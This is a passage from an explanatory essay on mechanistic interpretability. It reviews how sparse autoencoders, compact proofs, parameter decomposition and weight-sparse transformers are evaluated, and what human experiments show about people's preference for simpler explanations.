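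A test of the network's output is harder to pass by accident. Researchers can replace the network's hidden states with the autoencoder's approximations and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Heap and colleagues point out that this test is meaningless for a random network, which predicts badly either way. Still, the test starts with a behaviour that the explanation has to preserve.

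### Random parts in the autoencoder

A later study used trained language models but randomised the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested standard autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them together. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

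When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance and had the same length under the bit formula, about 370 bits per data point. The best recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Length and error together therefore did not show which dictionary was closest to the truth. When every direction was equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them, but another recovered only 3 of 3,200 while still explaining about two thirds of the variance.

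The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had random decoder directions that training could not change. The second had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, called "soft-frozen", training could change each decoder direction only if it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained all four kinds on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

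The soft-frozen autoencoders performed nearly as well as the ordinary ones. In one comparison on Gemma, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones. In another, descriptions of their features predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did as well or better at editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

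The "soft-frozen" baseline is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden state, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can raise a direction's cosine with almost any target to about 0.6. Training can therefore put a good deal of learned structure into these directions.

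The stricter baselines did worse on several measures. With fully random decoder directions, the variance explained fell to 58%, and the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With random encoder weights, only about 30% of features had descriptions more than 70% accurate. However, random decoder directions matched ordinary training in at least one setting, with a score of 0.70, on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, almost any concept will correlate with some of them by chance.

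Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. That seems right, though some of the evaluations are more informative than others. The gap in reconstruction between trained and fully random directions is large enough to be informative, but the search for one feature per concept gave almost no information about training in their experiments.

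### The length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. They judged each explanation by the length of its proof, measured as the computation needed to check it, and by how close the bound came to the true accuracy.

The networks were tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible lists. We can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them and counting the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, because it checks each list separately, like a lookup table.

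Understanding the network allows a shorter proof. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, so we don't need to test every list. For each largest number, we can find the other numbers that would interfere most with the head. If the network still gives the right answer with those, it will also do so with numbers that interfere less. This reduces the work to about 64^3 (262,144) cases. To shorten the proof further, we can replace the network's weight matrices with simpler approximations and bound the error.

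Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was the error left over after the simple approximation. This error has no visible structure, and in practice its parts mostly cancel out. A proof has to either check that they cancel, which takes many steps, or assume the worst case. For example, 1,000 leftover terms of size 0.01 with random signs add up to about 0.3, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 10. Several such allowances in a row can make the final bound useless.

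Unlike the other scores, this one cannot be inflated by a flexible map. A random network usually fails to find the largest number, and no valid proof can show otherwise. The proof also covers every input in the task, including any that the researchers never examined. The mechanism was simple enough for the researchers to work out independently, so they could compare the proofs with what they knew. However, the method has worked only on very small problems. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 512 has 50,257^512 possible inputs, and most of them have no agreed right answer, which a proof would need.

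### Breaking up the weights

A network's weights determine the computation that produces its hidden states. Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a short description to the weights by breaking them into simple pieces. The aim is to explain each output with as few pieces as possible.

The method went through two versions in 2025. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, every piece was as large as the network's entire set of weights, which made it too expensive for anything but small networks. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing random combinations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply a third version to a complete, though small, language model. It works as follows:

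1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece reads the hidden state along one direction and writes its result along another. A remainder covers whatever the pieces leave out.
2. Train a second network to give every piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at each position in a text.
3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is. A piece with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
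4. Choose some values of r at random, and search for others that damage the network's output as much as possible.
5. Adjust the pieces and their importances to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty on total importance and a further penalty on pieces that are important often.

The fourth step is meant to exclude trivial explanations. Suppose a network has a single weight, 3, and we care about two inputs, 1 and 2. We could invent a piece of size 3 for each input and a remainder of −3, which add up to the original weight. If we keep only the piece assigned to the current input, the output is exactly right. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network, with one invented piece for every data point, and call it a giant lookup table. The trick fails in the fourth step. On input 1, the second piece has importance 0, so we can leave it in, but the weight is then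 6 and the output is wrong.

At the other extreme, we could call the entire network one piece. The limit on the form of each piece prevents this, and the penalty on frequent use discourages milder cases, in which one piece does two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece is important at 100 positions, 50 for each job. Splitting it into two leaves the total importance at 100 but lowers the frequency penalty from about 666 to 567, because that penalty multiplies each piece's count by log2(1 + count), apart from a constant factor. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length, since a piece that the network uses more often must be specified more precisely to keep the total error small.

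### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, about 205 of them had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

They then measured how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation at which the model had reached the same loss:

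| Pieces switched on | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces therefore capture a good deal of the model's behaviour, but with them alone it performs about as well as it did early in training. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces matter very much. Deliberate searches for harmful combinations did more damage, raising the divergence from the original output to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320.

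Complete resistance to such searches may be unrealistic, because many unused pieces may each add a little noise that normally cancels out. If 500 pieces add 0.01 each and another 500 subtract 0.01 each, removing only the second group raises the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same combination of pieces for many texts at once, so that it is harder to exploit the noise in any one text. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

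For comparison, the researchers trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation. When each method used its standard training objective, parameter decomposition preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they had not been trained on. A language model rated the two kinds of parts about equally coherent, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

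The clearest difference was in splitting. As the transcoders' dictionaries grew, the number of features in use grew almost as fast. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, though they counted use differently here. We would expect this if the pieces reflect something about the network, but it could also come from a consistent bias in the method. Decomposing a network with random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

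The 2025 versions recovered the correct parts of artificial networks whose workings the researchers already knew, which is some evidence in their favor. In the language model, the weights of one pair of attention pieces suggested that the pair directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. The researchers then removed that layer's query-side pieces one at a time, and only removing the one from this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

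Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to use an explanation to change the model's behaviour. They altered the output of one of several pieces that were active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples did less damage near the emoticons but more in unrelated text. They say they picked a favourable case, so the result shows that the pieces can be useful for control, but not how often.

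### Short lists of weights and short accounts of computation

Despite these results, the complete set of pieces is not much shorter than the model. Each piece consists of two lists containing 1,536 to 3,840 numbers in total, depending on the matrix. By our count, the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they explain. The saving comes from having to consider only about 2% of the pieces at a time, which may be a large gain for someone studying a particular output.

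Bushnaq and colleagues give a more basic warning. They want a short description of the computation, and they call a short list of the weights it uses "merely a proxy measure" for one. Suppose two pieces send the values a and b to a unit that computes max(0, a + b). Knowing that both pieces matter doesn't tell us whether the unit adds two quantities or responds only when both are present. That depends on the values a and b take and on the unit's threshold. The researchers also say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and that their penalties may not be the best available.

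Their study of brackets shows how the proxy can mislead. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that reproduces this prediction and found a graph of only 14. The graph includes some of the main steps, and removing two of its pieces from the original model cut the probability to 0.046. But the graph failed completely when the researchers searched for harmful combinations of the other pieces. The model also predicts the closing bracket two tokens earlier, directly after "u", and a graph for that prediction needed 162 pieces to withstand such a search. The 14-piece graph would score better on length, but the researchers call it a very incomplete account.

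Even the larger graphs only record how strongly one piece influences another, so nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. If an explanation means a causal model with a mechanism for every variable, these graphs are incomplete explanations.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

The experiments described so far look for short explanations of networks that were not trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections.

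To find a circuit, they chose a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a fixed level, replacing each removed unit's activity with its average. The remaining units form the circuit, and its size is the score. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

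The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in a sentence or two. One unit in an early layer detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Removing this circuit destroyed the model's ability to do the task, while removing everything else left that ability largely intact.

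Searching for a small circuit can create the behaviour it is supposed to find. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed that choosing which connections to keep can make a large network with random weights classify images well. This is less of a concern for Gao and colleagues, because their intact model already does the task and fails when they remove the circuit. Pruning a random network of the same size to the same loss would show how much the search contributes.

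Making the weights sparser to get smaller circuits also reduced the models' general ability. Larger models eased this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. A circuit in a sparse model also may not resemble the mechanism an ordinary model uses for the same task. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models to connect to an existing dense one, but describe the results as preliminary.

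Gao and colleagues used one of their circuits to predict the model's behavior on inputs they had not used to find the circuit. The model has to close the right number of brackets at the end of a nested list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text, so it measures their density rather than their number. Two opening brackets among twenty tokens give the same average as one among ten. The researchers therefore expected the model to underestimate the nesting depth of long lists, and it did.

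## Studies of whether people judge and use shorter explanations better

Researchers have tested whether people accept shorter explanations and can use them, neither of which can be determined by counting an explanation's bits. The main experiments, from 2007 to 2021, used invented diseases and simple models, not language models. They also show that people can find an explanation satisfying when it is probably false.

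### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to choose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's two symptoms. Disease A causes both, while diseases B and C cause one each. In the first experiment, with 48 students, 96% of those who didn't know how common the diseases were chose A alone.

That choice makes sense if all three diseases are equally rare, because two rare diseases seldom occur together. In the next experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Disease A always affected 50 aliens, but B and C became more common from one group to the next, until an alien was ten times as likely to have both as to have A. Each row below describes 18 students, and we calculated the last two columns.

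| Odds of A against B and C together | Chose A | Expected from the odds alone | Expected with a 4-to-1 head start for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | 40% | 73% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 9% | 29% |

Most students still chose A, the simpler explanation, when B and C together were twice as likely, but not when they were ten times as likely. Lombrozo estimated that the students as a group initially treated A as about four times as probable as B and C together (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) later found a similar pattern in preschool children.

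A 4-to-1 preference corresponds to 2 bits, but the students were not choosing the explanation with the fewest bits. In the last row, 610 aliens have B and 620 have C. With surprise measured as before, A comes to 3.9 bits, and B and C together come to 0.6. A code based on how common the diseases are would make the two-disease explanation 3.3 bits shorter, yet 39% of the students chose A. Counting causes gives the same ranking as counting bits only if the causes are about equally rare.

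Much of the preference disappeared when the students didn't have to work out the combined probability themselves. Lombrozo repeated the 2-to-3 case with new students and told them that about 73 aliens had both B and C. Only 17% chose A, compared with 61% before. Asking for the "most likely" explanation without giving the combined figure had less effect, and 46% still chose A.

Choosing the simple explanation may also have distorted what people remembered. In another experiment, 108 students saw individual aliens' test results instead of reading totals. When B and C together were twice as likely as A, students who had chosen A, the simple explanation, estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while the others estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

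### Which causes people count

In Lombrozo's experiments, the explanation with fewer causes also had fewer causes that nothing else explained. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), separated the two. They described a disease R that can cause two others, S and T, which together produce an alien's symptoms. S and T can also arise without R. Participants could choose between these explanations:

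- R caused S and T. This names three diseases but leaves only R unexplained.
- S and T arose independently. This names two diseases and leaves both unexplained.

Most participants (83%) chose the explanation with R. Others saw a chain in which R can cause S, and S alone produces the symptoms. Including R then adds a disease without reducing the number of unexplained ones, and only 44% included it. The analysis covered only 36 people, but the difference suggests that people count only unexplained causes. This resembles Friedman's view that we understand more when we have to take fewer independent facts as given.

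In a larger experiment, 291 people first saw the test results of 120 aliens. In one group, S and T occurred together without R twice as often as with R, but 69% of people chose the explanation that included R, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen in proportion to the frequencies. In the chain version, choices did follow the frequencies. The analysis excluded about half of the recruits because they failed the reading checks, though looser checks gave similar results.

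A third experiment, with 168 people, varied whether participants chose an explanation before or after reporting how many aliens of each kind they had seen. When the evidence didn't favour R, those who chose it first were the most likely to misremember the evidence as supporting it, so the choice itself contributed to the error.

Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people like a single root cause because it compresses information that helps them predict and intervene. In their last experiment, with 117 people, the explanation with a root cause became more popular as the link from that cause to its two effects became stronger. They point out that Kolmogorov complexity contains no causal information, so a measure of this kind of simplicity might have to add it. Chu and Tenenbaum propose that probability alone explains one form of the preference. If they are right, that form doesn't show that people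 value simplicity for its own sake.

### When people prefer more causes

People who judge explanations of real events often prefer the more complicated ones. In one experiment, 235 people in the United States each rated one of 24 explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", on topics including history, law and public health. Most of the explanations were several sentences long. Those with more root causes got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer ones (0.60).

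Longer explanations may differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length, so a second experiment controlled what the longer ones added. For each of six facts, such as the growth of China's population under the one-child policy, it used two explanations and a third that joined them. Of 90 participants, 75 gave the joined explanations higher average ratings than the separate ones. However, the joined explanation was rated clearly higher than the more popular of its two parts for only three of the six facts.

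These results don't contradict the experiments with aliens, where either diagnosis fully accounted for the symptoms. Several causes can contribute to population growth, and adding one may make the growth seem less surprising. But people may also accept the added causes without checking them. One explanation cited a falling death rate in China, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

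Later experiments tested when the preference for simple explanations changes. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* found that people prefer simplicity more strongly in physical systems than in social ones, and more strongly when causes always produce their effects than when chance is involved. In an experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found the strongest preference when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when the causes explained a single effect and reversed under another causal structure.

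In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil explain such differences with two opposing rules of thumb. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. The two parts of a two-part code measure similar things, since a more probable explanation takes fewer bits to state and a better fit needs fewer corrections. But the code measures fit by counting the corrections, while people may only be guessing at it from how complicated the explanation looks.

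Lim and Oppenheimer propose instead in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people expect an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. If they are right, people might find a short explanation of a language model's behaviour unsatisfying even if it were correct, because the behaviour looks very complicated.

### What slows people down

Researchers can measure whether people can use an explanation more easily than whether it is good. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules, supposedly from a machine-learning system, for choosing meals or medicines that suited an alien under various conditions. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one condition would change the recommendation.

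The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over an answer. Each person saw rules that varied in only one or two respects. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Medicines (seconds) | Meals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
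| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Both results about concepts were statistically significant in both settings after correcting for the number of tests. The effects of length were less certain because, by the reported p-values, they were significant after the correction only for medicines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered most, so they may have spent more time on difficult rules to avoid mistakes.

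People in this experiment took longer with named concepts, but compression often works by giving a repeated pattern a name. Suppose a set of rules uses the condition "calm or nodding and sunny" twice. Writing it out both times takes ten words, while defining a one-word name for it and using the name twice takes eight.

Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan, because readers had to look in more places. The names were also new, and participants had little time to learn them. Familiar names can help, just as the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made a program faster to follow. A researcher who uses the same circuit every day might therefore benefit from names that would slow a newcomer down.

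### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people on models that researchers usually consider easy to follow. Participants had to work out a model's prediction for an input, and then its prediction after a small change to that input. They made more mistakes on models that took more operations to run.

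The number of operations measures running time, which can be unrelated to length. By our count, running the circuit for the 20-input equality function takes 19 gate operations. The table is far longer than the circuit, but finding the right row takes only 20 comparisons if the rows are ordered, because each input value halves the number of rows left. Slack and colleagues' result is therefore more direct support for penalizing running time than for penalizing length.

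### Catching a model's mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, using models that predict house prices. The researchers varied how many features a model used and whether participants could see its internal workings or only its predictions.

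People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but the researchers did not find that they followed its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

The result shows that an explanation can pass a test of prediction and still make a safety check worse. It doesn't show that shorter explanations hide more errors than longer ones, because the harm came from showing the model's workings. If information overload was the cause, shortening the explanation might even help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should test such effects instead of relying on intuition.

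The amount of detail can also affect trust. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors. Overly detailed explanations increased people's trust but led them to rely on the systems too much. With short explanations or none, people avoided relying on the systems too much but trusted them less.

### Comparing bits with human judgments

The experiments counted causes, lines, concepts or operations rather than bits, so the comparisons with bits are our own. These comparisons suggest that people sometimes, but not reliably, prefer explanations with fewer bits or find them easier. Extra rules and concepts usually take more bits and more of people's time, but naming a repeated concept can save bits while slowing people down. To test the effect of bit length directly, researchers could write the same explanation in several codes of different lengths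 and measure how well people use each version.

The preference for few unexplained causes would be a poor way to choose between explanations of a network. The only unexplained causes in a causal model of a network are its inputs. The trivial two-variable model groups them into one variable, so it has one unexplained cause and counts as simpler than the pairwise circuit, which has four. People might still reject the trivial model for being uninformative, but the experiments with aliens don't show whether they would, because every diagnosis that people seriously considered named specific diseases.

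Heap et al. and Bushnaq et al. used language models instead of human judges. A language model can process a long or oddly worded description that a person would struggle with, so its scores are not direct evidence about people.

The human experiments also did not test faithfulness. Lombrozo told participants how the diseases worked, and Lage and colleagues wrote the rules participants applied. Participants therefore did not have to discover whether an explanation matched a hidden mechanism, which is usually what we want to know about a neural network. For example, people given the crosswise circuit could predict the hand-built network's outputs as well as people given the pairwise one.

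A better test would ask people to predict the results of interchange interventions, then compare their predictions with what the network does. People who relied on the crosswise circuit would do no better than guessing on the exchanges of h1 and h2 described earlier.
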